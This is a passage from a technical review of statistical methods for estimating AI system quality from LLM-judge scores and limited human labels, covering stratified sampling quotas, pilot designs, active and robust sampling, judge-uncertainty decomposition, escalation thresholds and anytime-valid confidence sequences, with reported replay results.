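Correcting the judge without any score bins cut the MSE by 5 to 38 per cent in the preference configurations, almost exactly the same range as sorting into bins without correction. But once responses were sorted into ten bins, the best fixed linear correction lowered the MSE by only another 1.00 to 5.27 per cent across all 27 configurations (the eight for preferences and one for each question-answering system). Responses in the same bin have nearly the same score, so little remains to correct.

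Even that small gain requires knowing the best *b* for every bin, which Liu and colleagues calculated from the full archive. When they estimated a separate *b* for each bin from the sampled labels, the noise outweighed the benefit and the MSE rose by 3 to 9 per cent in the preference configurations. Estimating one *b* for each natural group brought the MSE back to about the level of the plain average. Curved corrections did no better. Much of StratPPI's advantage over ordinary PPI may therefore have come from its bins.

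Adding bins can increase the MSE. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, ten bins in each of four task categories make 40 groups, 30 of which get only two labels. Five bins per category gave a slightly lower MSE. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with five to ten bins, and using fewer when labels are scarce.

### Two systems, opposite results

Score-based quotas can be set without labels, but they work only if the judge is uncertain about the same responses on which people's verdicts vary. They lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems and four of the eight preference configurations. Across the question-answering systems, the change in MSE ranged from a 49.5 per cent reduction to a 71.7 per cent increase.

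The reduction was for RTR-2, a system that retrieves documents before it answers. In each of its five lowest-scoring bins, people had given all 100 answers the same verdict. Proportional quotas put 25 labels in every bin, so half of the 250 labels went to bins where two per bin would have been enough. AutoAIS's low scores in those bins implied little variation, so score-based quotas moved many of the labels to bins where people's verdicts differed. The MSE fell to 0.505 of its value under proportional quotas.

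The gain comes partly from the small pool. In a bin of only 100 answers, going from 25 labels to 50 cuts the variance of the bin's average by two thirds, because half of the answers are then known. In a very large bin, the same change would cut it by half. With a budget of 50 labels instead of 250, score-based quotas cut RTR-2's MSE by 29 per cent.

The increase was for "Post + reranking", a system that answers first and then looks for a supporting document. AutoAIS scored the answers in the highest-scoring bin as almost certain to be supported by the cited documents, but people found support for only 77 per cent of them. The human labels therefore had a standard deviation of 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5 for yes-or-no labels. Because near-certain scores imply almost no variation, the rule cut the bin's quota from 25 labels to five. The bin's contribution to the MSE rose more than sixfold,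 and the extra labels in other bins did not offset the rise.

An evaluator might not notice the problem, because about one time in four people find support for all five sampled answers, and the labels then seem to confirm the judge's confidence. With a budget of 100 labels for this system, 95% intervals contained the true value only 85.5% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of overconfidence by changing the judges' probabilities while keeping the bins fixed. Sharpening the probabilities, which turns 0.8 into about 0.94, raised the MSE in 26 of the 27 configurations. Softening them, which turns 0.8 into about 0.67, lowered the MSE in 20. In one configuration, softening lowered the MSE even though it made the scores less accurate on average, so part of the benefit may come simply from less extreme quotas.

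No quotas could have helped much in some archives. Liu and colleagues used all the human labels to find the best possible quotas, which reduced the MSE by only 1 to 3 per cent in the AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena configurations. For HelpSteer3, the reduction was 8 per cent with one judge and 11 per cent with the other. These figures are close to the 5 to 10 per cent that Mozer and colleagues expected in favourable cases. For the question-answering systems, the reduction ranged from 8 to 69 per cent, because some of their bins were nearly unanimous and others evenly split.

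### Learning quotas from a pilot

A pilot can reveal a bin like the one in Post + reranking, where people often disagree with a confident judge. Liu and colleagues spent a fifth of the budget on a proportional pilot, or two labels per bin if that was more. They then set *learned quotas* for the remaining labels based on how widely the pilot residuals varied in each bin. To limit the effect of noise, they used the square root of each estimated standard deviation, not the standard deviation itself.

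The evaluator then has to combine the two rounds. *Pooling*, the obvious method, averages all the labels in a bin. It can be biased if the pilot's results influenced the later quotas. Suppose that 10 per cent of the answers in a large bin are unsupported and the evaluator labels five answers from the bin in the pilot. If none of the five is unsupported, the rule adds five more labels; otherwise, it adds 45.

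| Pilot result | Chance | Later labels | Average pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsupported answers | 59% | 5 | 5.0% |
| At least one | 41% | 45 | 11.4% |

The overall average is 7.6 per cent instead of 10, because the final estimate keeps more of the error from a low pilot estimate than from a high one. A pilot that happens to find no unsupported answers makes up half of the final sample, whereas one that finds too many is outnumbered nine to one by later labels, which correct most of the error. In the replays, the bias reached 1.83 percentage points for one of the question-answering systems.

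Liu and colleagues also tried two unbiased methods. *Completion*, which Choi and colleagues also use, applies the later labels only to responses outside the pilot. This wastes information, and it raised the MSE by 19 per cent even when the final quotas were proportional. A *composite* estimate recovers that loss by combining the pilot average with the completion estimate, using weights that the evaluator fixes before seeing the pilot results.

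With learned quotas, pooling beat the reference design for 14 of the 19 question-answering systems despite the bias, while the composite beat it for one and completion for none. The same labels therefore led to opposite conclusions about whether the pilot was worthwhile, depending only on how Liu and colleagues combined them.

A better comparison is with score-based quotas after the same proportional pilot. The pooled estimate then beat the reference for 17 of the 19 systems and learned quotas for all 19. The pilot's results don't affect these quotas, so the pooled estimate is unbiased and the evaluator could collect all the labels in one round, spreading a fifth proportionally and the rest according to the scores. The proportional fifth works like a minimum quota. For Post + reranking, it reduced the increase in MSE from 72 to 25 per cent, while RTR-2 kept its full gain. In the preference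 configurations, the MSE fell by 5 and 8 per cent for HelpSteer3 and stayed within about 1 per cent of the reference for the rest.

Learned quotas beat this design once Liu and colleagues shrank them toward the score-based quotas by averaging the two in each bin. The table covers the question-answering systems and uses pooling throughout.

| Quotas after the pilot | Systems with lower MSE than score-based quotas | Median MSE ratio | Coverage of 95% intervals |
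|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | – | 1.000 | 93.75–95.08% |
| Learned | 0 of 19 | 1.096 | 75.24–91.22% |
| Half learned, half proportional | 8 of 19 | 1.016 | 92.17–94.02% |
| Half learned, half score-based | 17 of 19 | 0.926 | 88.09–93.54% |

The success in 17 of 19 systems is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the systems answered the same questions and had the same automatic scorer. They are closer to one archive than to 19 independent tests. In the preference configurations, shrinking towards score-based quotas beat the score-based quotas in only one of eight cases, by 1.4 per cent. For HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, in every simulated pilot at least one of the 40 bins showed no variation, so the learned rule had no usable estimate for that bin and fell back on proportional quotas.

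### Why the intervals were too narrow

Liu and colleagues separated the two causes of the coverage failures by replacing the estimated variance with the variance calculated from the complete archive, which an evaluator would not have.

With learned quotas and the composite estimate, which is unbiased, interval coverage was 85 to 93 per cent across the 19 systems. Replacing the estimated variance with the archive's variance raised coverage to between 94 and 95 per cent. The estimated variances were right on average, but the typical one was only 55 to 75 per cent of the true value. Many samples contained too few surprises and produced narrow intervals. A few samples produced very wide intervals, but these didn't make up for the misses among the narrow ones.

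Pooling was also biased. Its intervals covered the true value 75 to 91 per cent of the time at first, and 87 to 95 per cent with the archive's variance. Coverage reached 95 per cent for all the systems only after Liu and colleagues also subtracted the bias. They advise against ordinary pooled intervals once pilot results have determined the quotas. Evaluators who need an interval can avoid this bias by fixing the quotas in advance, but they should still merge bins that would get only two or three labels.

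### Choosing the best system

A lower MSE for most systems can still lead to worse choices between them. Liu and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of the 19 question-answering systems, with 250 labels per system and the same questions for all of them where possible.

| Design | Pairs in the wrong order | Picks the best system | Share of top three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional quotas | 6.68% | 99.07% | 96.16% |
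| Score-based quotas | 6.85% | 97.21% | 94.49% |
| Pilot, then score-based | 6.41% | 98.67% | 96.08% |
| Pilot, then learned | 6.43% | 99.30% | 94.21% |
| Pilot, then half learned, half proportional | 6.27% | 99.29% | 96.25% |
| Pilot, then half learned, half score-based | 5.99% | 99.40% | 95.86% |

Score-based quotas lowered the MSE for 13 of the systems but raised the chance of picking the wrong winner from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent. With 100 labels per system, they raised that chance from 10.1 to 14.2 per cent.

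People found support for 71 per cent of answers from the best system, "RTR + reranking", compared with 66 per cent for the runner-up. Score-based quotas happened to raise the MSE of the best system's estimate by 51 per cent. Better estimates for systems far down the leaderboard could not make up for that, because those systems had almost no chance of being mistaken for the winner.

The errors in different systems' estimates also became less alike. When two systems answer the same labelled questions, an unusually hard set lowers both estimates, and much of the error cancels in the comparison. Score-based quotas select different questions for different systems, so less of the error cancels. The reduced cancellation explains about 80 per cent of the increase in the average variance of a comparison between two systems, but much less of the increase for comparisons between the winner and its closest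 rivals.

Drawing questions independently for each system reversed one of these results. Score-based quotas then put slightly fewer pairs in the wrong order than proportional quotas (7.7 against 7.8 per cent), but still picked the best system less often (96.0 against 98.0 per cent). An evaluator who wants to choose one system should therefore test how often a design picks the best one, using the planned number of labels and the planned way of sharing questions.

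### Updating quotas after every label

With a pilot, the evaluator must rely on one noisy estimate of each group's variation. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) proposes updating the estimates after every label while accounting for their remaining uncertainty.

If a group contains N responses with standard deviation σ and already has n labels, one more label reduces its part of the error in proportion to

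N²σ² / (n(n + 1))

If σ were known, always labelling a response from the group with the largest value of the formula would give the best possible quotas. *Greedy allocation* uses the current estimate of σ instead. Suppose two equally large groups have two yes-or-no labels each, and the labels agree in group A but differ in group B. The estimated σ for A is zero, so greedy allocation never labels another response from A while B has any left.

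TS-Neyman proceeds in four steps:

1. It collects at least two labels from every group.
2. For each group, it draws a plausible variance at random from a distribution that combines the labels so far with a starting guess. The draws vary widely when a group has few labels.
3. It puts the drawn variances into the formula and labels a response from the group with the largest value.
4. It updates that group's distribution and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

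If the starting guess is a variance of 0.25 and counts for as much as two labels, group A would have about a 29 per cent chance of getting the next label. As labels accumulate, the draws settle near the true variances and the quotas approach the Neyman allocation.

Morikawa and colleagues replayed CivilComments, an archive of online comments with human labels for toxicity. They trained an ordinary text classifier and estimated how often it misclassified a comment. Across five groups of comments, split by the classifier's confidence, the error rate ranged from 31.2 per cent (least confident) to 2.1 per cent (most confident). The table gives each method's MSE relative to that of quotas set from the true standard deviations. *Two-stage* allocation estimates the standard deviations once, from a pilot.

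| Labels | Equal quotas | Two-stage | Greedy | TS-Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 3.29 | 6.21 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 8.35 | 17.22 | 1.05 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.73 | 33.60 | 1.08 |

The figure of 0.90 is probably due to chance, since there were only 500 replays and the comparison quotas are close to the best possible. The two plug-in methods do worse relative to the best quotas as the budget grows, because a group that looks uniform in the pilot gets few further labels. Its error then stays the same while the best design's error keeps falling. With 2,000 labels, the best quota for the least confident group was 703; greedy allocation gave it 1,506 and TS-Neyman gave it 695.

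TS-Neyman is useful mostly because it avoids these failures. Its MSE was 7 to 14 per cent below that of equal quotas, which are close to proportional quotas here because each group is a fifth of the pool. A slightly larger pilot can sometimes protect the simpler methods. In one simulation with continuous scores, starting with two labels per group gave greedy allocation an MSE 68 per cent above the best, while starting with five allowed it to match the best. Five labels would not be enough for CivilComments, because a pilot of that size would find no errors 90 per cent of the time in a group with a 2.1 per cent error rate.

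The CivilComments replay has no language-model judge and uses the classifier's confidence only to define the groups. TS-Neyman also needs each verdict before it can choose the next response, whereas people usually label in batches. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, but they report errors for their replays, not interval coverage. Like pooling, TS-Neyman averages all of a group's labels even though early results influenced how many labels the group received, so evaluators should check its intervals before relying on them.

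Morikawa and colleagues also warn that a method designed to estimate one overall average may give few labels to groups that are small or vary little, even when those groups matter for safety or fairness. The hospital's crisis conversations might be one such group. They recommend that evaluators set minimum quotas, decide beforehand which subgroup results to report, and publish how many labels each group received.

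### Limiting the judge's error rates

Liu and colleagues' replays show that a fitted correction is often too noisy to help when each bin has few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces that noise by limiting how good or bad the judge can be.

Their method jointly estimates the model's failure rate, the share of failures that the judge catches and the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. It chooses the values that make the human labels and the judge's verdicts most probable, but confines the judge's two rates to ranges based on the labelled sample. If the judge caught 16 of 20 labelled failures, for example, its estimated catch rate would have to lie between roughly 0.67 and 0.87. These 75 per cent ranges narrow as labels accumulate. The limits reduce variance but introduce some bias when the true rate lies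 outside them.

The stratified version does this separately within bins of judge confidence, using either proportional quotas or a rule that favours bins with uncertain labels. Shen and colleagues report that its MSE was up to roughly 30 per cent lower than that of the strongest rival they considered, with the largest gains when labels were few. The version without bins beat other methods without bins by at most about 9 per cent.

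Bins may also make the limits less reliable. In a bin where people have found no failures, the labels contain no information about how many the judge would catch. The method initially assumes that every catch rate is equally likely, so a 75 per cent range with equal tails would run from 0.125 to 0.875 and exclude a judge that catches 95 per cent of failures. An evaluator should compare the method with a plain human average in the same bins, which Liu and colleagues found hard to beat.

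### What archived labels leave out

An archived label often combines several people's opinions. In AttributedQA it is the majority verdict of five raters, and in AlpacaFarm it is usually the average of four votes. Suppose each rater has an 80 per cent chance of calling an answer supported. A majority of five would call it supported 94 per cent of the time, and the variance of the verdict would be 0.055, compared with 0.16 for a single rater. An evaluator who pays for one reader per response will therefore get more variable labels. The unanimous bins that made unequal quotas so valuable for RTR-2 might not be unanimous when each response has only one reader.

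HelpSteer3 has a different gap. Before releasing it, its creators removed comparisons on which people strongly disagreed. Liu and colleagues can't recover those comparisons or the cost of labelling them, so the replays leave out some of the responses that most need several readers.

The evaluated models are also old. AttributedQA dates from 2022, and the Chatbot Arena comparisons set GPT-4 against rivals such as GPT-3.5, while one of the judges is a Qwen model from 2026. Dorner and colleagues found that judges save the most labels when they are much stronger than the model under evaluation, so these preference replays may overstate how much judge scores help with a new model. The question-answering replays may understate it, because AutoAIS is old too and a current judge might give more accurate scores.

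Replays also leave out changes that can occur between two rounds of labelling. A vendor may update the assistant or the judge, users may start asking different questions, and reviewers may become stricter with practice. A replay draws both the pilot and the second round from the same fixed set of verdicts, so none of these changes can affect the result. In live labelling, stricter reviewers would make bins with many second-round labels look worse than bins that relied mostly on the pilot, even if the responses were equally good.

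Researchers could test whether learned quotas still work after such changes by setting the quotas from one month's labels and measuring the error on the next month's responses. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Morikawa and colleagues did this. The test would need an archive of dated responses with full human labels for every month. It would also need one set of responses that people rescored each month, to show whether the assistant or the reviewers had changed.

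## Experiments on choosing individual responses

Sorting responses into bins gives every response in a bin the same chance of being labelled by a human. An evaluator can instead set the chance separately for each response. This can match human labelling more closely to the judge's expected errors, but predicting those errors badly does more damage because no group quota limits the effect.

### Active statistical inference

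Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, worked out a general method for doing this:

1. Predict the size of the judge's error on each response.
2. Make each response's inclusion probability proportional to that prediction, scaled so that the expected number of labels equals the budget.
3. Select each response independently with that probability, as in Poisson sampling.
4. Correct the judge's average over the pool with the labelled residuals, each divided by its inclusion probability.

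Like poor groups, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as no probability is zero. With equal probabilities, the method becomes ordinary PPI.

For numerical scores, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past labels to predict how far the first model's score will be from the human score, though soft memberships could also predict this. For pass/fail labels, they use the first model's estimate of the chance that its verdict is wrong.

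None of the experiments concerned language models. One used a survey taken after the 2020 US election to estimate how many people approved of each candidate's messages. Active sampling needed about 25 per cent fewer labels than uniform sampling that used the same predictions. When estimating the relationship between age and income in census data, it needed over 60 per cent fewer. In both cases, half of the data went into training the predictor, and the savings don't count the labels used for that training.

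Active sampling did worse than uniform sampling when the predictor was poor. With a predictor trained on only ten survey answers, it needed roughly a sixth more labels, judging by the reported savings. When that predictor was updated after every 100 new answers, active sampling needed 30 to 35 per cent fewer labels than uniform sampling.

### What a confident mistake costs

Suppose the hospital's staff now mark replies pass or fail, and the hospital can pay for 300 labels on its 10,000 replies. The judge gives a verdict on every reply and estimates the chance that the verdict is wrong: 20 per cent for half of the replies and 0.2 per cent for the rest. If the inclusion probabilities are proportional to these estimates, each reply in the first half has a 5.9 per cent chance of getting a human label, and each of the rest has a 0.059 per cent chance.

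Now suppose the judge is overconfident and has wrongly passed 100 of the trusted replies instead of 10. Each of these mistakes adds 1,682 to the sum in the variance formula, compared with about 32 under uniform sampling.

The hospital would label only about three of the 5,000 trusted replies. In 94 per cent of samples, these would include none of the 100 mistakes, so the estimated pass rate would be about one point too high on average and its confidence interval too narrow. In the other samples, a single labelled mistake would count as 1,683 replies and lower the estimated pass rate by 17 points.

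The table compares four ways of setting the probabilities. The last two columns give the standard error of the estimated pass rate in percentage points.

| Inclusion probabilities | Doubtful reply | Trusted reply | Judge's confidence correct | Judge overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Proportional to chance of error | 5.9% | 0.059% | 1.81 | 4.29 |
| Half of each | 4.5% | 1.5% | 1.48 | 1.67 |
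| Proportional to square root of chance of error | 5.5% | 0.55% | 1.38 | 1.89 |

The second design is no more precise than uniform sampling, even when the judge's confidence is correct. A reply whose verdict has probability *q* of being wrong adds about *q*/π to the variance sum, where π is the reply's inclusion probability. If π is proportional to *q*, every reply adds the same amount, and the total equals the total under uniform sampling. Under the square-root rule for Poisson sampling, the best inclusion probabilities are proportional to the square root of *q*.

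Zrnic and Candès also derive this rule, but for pass/fail labels they use the chance of error itself and then mix the probabilities with uniform ones. They present the mixing as protection against bad predictions, but in this example the method also needs it to beat uniform sampling when the predictions are good.

### Robust sampling

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use data to choose how much to mix. They move the active probabilities towards uniform ones along a path that keeps the expected number of labels fixed. On their recommended path, the inclusion probability is proportional to

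(active probability)^(1 − ρ)

where ρ runs from 0 (active sampling) to 1 (uniform sampling). Halfway along, at ρ = ½, this turns the second design in the table into the fourth. That may be why this path did better than the two alternatives on the election survey.

To choose ρ, the evaluator labels an initial batch and uses it to predict the squared residual of every response. Li and colleagues suppose that these predictions could be wrong by up to a set total amount, calculate the worst variance this could cause at each ρ, and choose the ρ for which it is smallest. The less reliable the predictions, the closer the result is to uniform sampling. If the active probabilities came from the same predictions, minimising the expected variance without allowing for error would always select ρ = 0 and so offer no protection against errors in them.

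In one simulation with 7,000 items and 1,400 labels, the predictions implied that errors in one region were five times as large as in another, when they were about twice as large. Active sampling was only as precise as uniform sampling with 1,213 labels, whereas robust sampling was as precise as uniform sampling with 1,491.

On the election survey, active sampling had a much higher variance than uniform sampling when the initial batch was small. Li and colleagues counted the initial labels towards the budget and found that robust sampling was at least as precise as both other methods for every batch size they tried.

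They also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people would label for political leaning, politeness and misinformation. Choosing texts directly by that confidence often gave wide intervals. Robust sampling was almost never less precise than uniform sampling and sometimes much more precise, so an unreliable confidence score can still be useful if it has limited influence on which texts are chosen.

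Robust active sampling is mathematically guaranteed to be no worse than uniform sampling in large samples, provided that the evaluator estimates the best ρ accurately. The guarantee does not cover comparisons with score bins. In Liu and colleagues' replays, robust active sampling beat score bins for only four of the 19 question-answering systems.

An evaluator can also limit the effect of small probabilities when calculating the estimate. When ranking models, Sargent and colleagues give the judge a separate weight for each pair of models, which can be close to zero where the judge is inaccurate. For a pair that people seldom compare, a suitable weight shrinks the residuals before the method divides them by a small probability.

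### Ignorance and disagreement

The expected residual for a response can be large because the judge has too little information to predict what people think of it, or because the judge predicts that people disagree about it. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, argues that experts should label the responses for which the judge lacks information, because labels supply that information but can't reduce real disagreement.

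Lail asks the judge to predict how people's verdicts on a response would divide, then treats that prediction as if it were a certain number of human labels. This number is the *trust* in the prediction:

estimated share = (trust × predicted share + number of people who gave that verdict) / (trust + number of labels)

Suppose the judge predicts that 70 per cent of pharmacists would pass a reply, and three pharmacists all fail it. The estimated share who would pass it falls to 44 per cent with a trust of 5, but only to 66 per cent with a trust of 50.

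A regression fitted to the existing labels estimates how much to trust the judge's prediction for each response. Its inputs include the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how similar the response is to those already labelled.

The model then splits the total uncertainty about the next person's verdict into expected disagreement and ignorance. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 1 bit for an even split between two verdicts and 0 when everyone gives the same one. For example, two replies could each have an estimated pass share of 50 per cent, with trust and labels adding up to 2 for the first and 100 for the second. The total uncertainty is 1 bit for both, but ignorance accounts for 0.28 bits in the first case and 0.007 in the second. Another label would reduce the expected squared error about 1,100 times as much for the first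 reply, but ranking by total uncertainty would give both replies the same priority.

The distinction matters less when the evaluator wants an average over the pool. If people split evenly on a response and the judge correctly predicts that, more labels won't improve its estimate. But any one person's verdict still differs from the judge's score by 0.5, and dividing by a small inclusion probability magnifies this residual as it would a judge's mistake. Active inference should therefore include disagreement in the expected error. Lail's ranking suits an evaluator who instead wants to know what people think of particular responses.

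### Five hundred dice

Testing the split requires knowing how much people really disagree, which is seldom possible, so Lail began with 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose exact probabilities were known. Each die stood for a response, its faces for the possible verdicts, and its rolls for human labels. A fair die represented a response that divides people evenly.

The judge, GPT-5.6-terra, read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would fall and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The four kinds of description ranged from no information to strong information. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

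| Information about the die | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

(Lail's two tables give different errors for the directional descriptions.)

The judge stated the highest confidence when it had no information about a die, and low confidence when its predictions were almost perfect. Perhaps it treated a die with no description as fair and reported its confidence in that assumption. An evaluator who saw only the numbers could not have known this. Choosing dice for further rolls by lowest stated confidence was no better than choosing them at random.

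Lail's estimates separated the two kinds of uncertainty fairly well. Estimated ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true disagreement. Estimated disagreement correlated at 0.45 with the true disagreement and −0.12 with the actual error.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the regression was given the kind of description the judge had received for each die. Evaluators of chatbot replies have no such direct measure of what the judge knows. Total uncertainty also predicted error nearly as well as estimated ignorance did, with a correlation of 0.57.

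### ChaosNLI

The second experiment used ChaosNLI, an archive of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Lail gave the model between 0 and 10 of these labels for each pair, then used several rules to choose a tenth of the pairs for more labels. Lail measured how much the new labels reduced the model's error, using 50 separate labels per pair as the correct answer.

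| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed | Difference from total uncertainty (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Most ignorance | 15.0 | +6.8 (1.7 to 11.9) |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 | +6.1 (0.0 to 12.4) |
| Largest expected benefit from one label | 12.7 | +4.5 (−2.2 to 9.4) |
| Least certain estimate | 12.1 | +3.9 (−1.7 to 10.7) |
| Random | 8.3 | +0.1 (−5.5 to 5.6) |
| Most total uncertainty | 8.2 | – |
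| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 | −0.1 (−5.8 to 5.1) |
| Most total uncertainty, including existing labels | 6.9 | −1.2 (−6.0 to 3.3) |

(The error removed is the total over all the chosen pairs, with each pair's error measured on the same scale from 0 to 2 as for the dice.)

Choosing by ignorance removed 83 per cent more error than choosing by total uncertainty, but total uncertainty did no better than random choice. Simply labelling the pairs that had the fewest labels did almost as well as Lail's method, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Lail had also planned to judge the method by the expected benefit from one label, but that comparison was inconclusive.

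The fewest-labels rule did well because the regression gave the judge's prediction about the same weight on every pair, roughly that of five labels. Differences in ignorance between pairs therefore came almost entirely from how many labels each pair already had. The hospital starts with no labels on any reply, so if the judge's predictions were again weighted equally, Lail's ranking would nearly match the ranking by total uncertainty. A better test needs responses on which the judge's knowledge varies widely, and verdicts from many people on each response. Lail knows of no public archive with both.

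### Letting people decide the hard cases

Some evaluators want a verdict on every response instead of an estimated average. They can accept the judge's verdict when the judge is confident and pass on, or *escalate*, the other cases. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate.

The method starts with about 500 randomly chosen human labels. It tests the highest confidence threshold first, counts how often the judge's accepted verdicts disagree with people, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds the target. For example, if the judge disagrees with people on 5 of 100 accepted cases, the upper limit with 90 per cent confidence is about 9.1 per cent. That threshold would meet a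 10 per cent target but not an 8 per cent one.

A better confidence measure lets the judge decide more cases. Jung and colleagues show the judge examples of several people's past preferences, ask it to imitate each person, and use the agreement between the imitations as the measure of confidence. With GPT-4-turbo on one set of chat replies, this measure ranked a correct verdict above a wrong one 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the judge's stated confidence, which was barely better than chance.

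On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the target was 85 per cent agreement with people. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85 per cent met the target in only one of 1,000 trials. The calibrated method met it in 91 per cent of trials, but gave verdicts on only 63 per cent of the comparisons. The method tried two cheaper models first, and less than a fifth of its verdicts came from GPT-4. When no model was confident enough, the method gave no verdict, and an evaluator could send those comparisons to people.

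People also found the cases the judges left undecided harder. On average, 81.5 per cent of readers chose the majority verdict on these cases, compared with 90.2 per cent on the cases the judges decided. A single reader would therefore disagree with the majority on nearly one undecided case in five. Several readers could show how opinion is divided, but might not settle the disagreement.

*SCOPE* (2026), by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, takes a similar approach, with a measure of uncertainty designed to cancel the judge's preference bias. The user sets the acceptable error rate, and a stricter limit leaves more cases undecided. The method works only for choices between two responses, and it needs more access to the judge than some commercial models allow.

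### Why escalated cases cannot give an average

Suppose the hospital's judge decides 8,000 replies and passes 95 per cent of them. People read the other 2,000 and pass 60 per cent. The 60 per cent describes only the replies that were difficult for the judge, and no weighting can make it represent all 10,000, because the 8,000 that the judge decided had no chance of a human label.

Combining the two sets of verdicts gives a pass rate of 88 per cent. But if the hospital knows only that at most 10 per cent of the judge's verdicts are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from 80 to 92 per cent. The errors could all be replies that the judge wrongly passed, or they could include every reply that it failed.

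The hospital could solve this by having people also read a random 200 of the 8,000 replies. It could then use the average residual in that sample to correct the judge, and the standard error of the overall pass rate would be at most about 1.8 percentage points. The hospital could instead use the random labels that set the threshold, if they came from the same pool.

### Choosing a set to test the judge

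An evaluator may want to know how reliable the judge is before using it. Unell and colleagues designed Metric Match for this purpose. It selects a whole set of responses, using other language models as stand-ins for people:

1. Several models score every response in the pool, and the evaluator calculates the judge's average agreement with them.
2. The evaluator draws 20 random sets of the size that the budget allows.
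3. The evaluator picks the set in which the judge's agreement with the models is closest to its agreement over the whole pool.
4. People label that set, and their agreement with the judge becomes the estimate.

If the judge's correlation with the other models is 0.62 over the pool and 0.55, 0.61 and 0.70 in three candidate sets, people would label the second set, because its correlation is closest to the pool's. The method assumes that a set where the judge agrees with other models about as much as it does over the pool is also one where it agrees with people about as much as it does over the pool.

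Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, Metric Match reduced the average error by 18.7 per cent compared with random selection. It needed 32.5 per cent fewer labels for the same accuracy, which saved up to $1,041.67 on a medical dataset. It had the lower average error in 84 per cent of comparisons. Its advantage was smaller in judging whether the judge's reliability exceeded a threshold, where it beat random selection 65 per cent of the time.

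Metric Match's estimate may be biased, which Unell and colleagues accept because an unbiased estimate from very few labels can be too noisy to use. If the models make the same mistakes, matching their agreement does not ensure that the chosen set contains the judge's typical errors. Metric Match is therefore better suited to a first check of a judge than to a result that needs a dependable confidence interval.

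### Stopping early

Evaluators often check results as they arrive and stop when the estimate looks precise enough. Repeated checks make ordinary confidence intervals less reliable, as they do ordinary tests. If an evaluator calculates a 95% interval at five equally spaced points during data collection, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 14 per cent.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* replaces the single interval with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals updated as responses arrive. There is at least a 95 per cent chance that every interval in the series contains the true average, so the evaluator can stop at any time without weakening the guarantee.

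The method, AAELI, first sends responses to people at a constant rate until it has enough labels (at least 30 in the experiments). It then uses the judges' outputs and the labels so far to predict how much human verdicts on each new response would vary, and sets the probability of a human audit in proportion to the predicted standard deviation. A fixed minimum probability prevents the very large weights that a confident mistake can produce. The guarantee holds only if the evaluator sets each probability before seeing the label.

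On Chatbot Arena, AAELI needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to a total width of 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest competing method. AAELI lets the evaluator stop at any time, but this flexibility requires more labels. With a sample size fixed in advance, an ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most about 385 randomly sampled labels, even without a judge. A fixed sample size is therefore usually better for an evaluator who can commit to a budget and analyse the labels only once.
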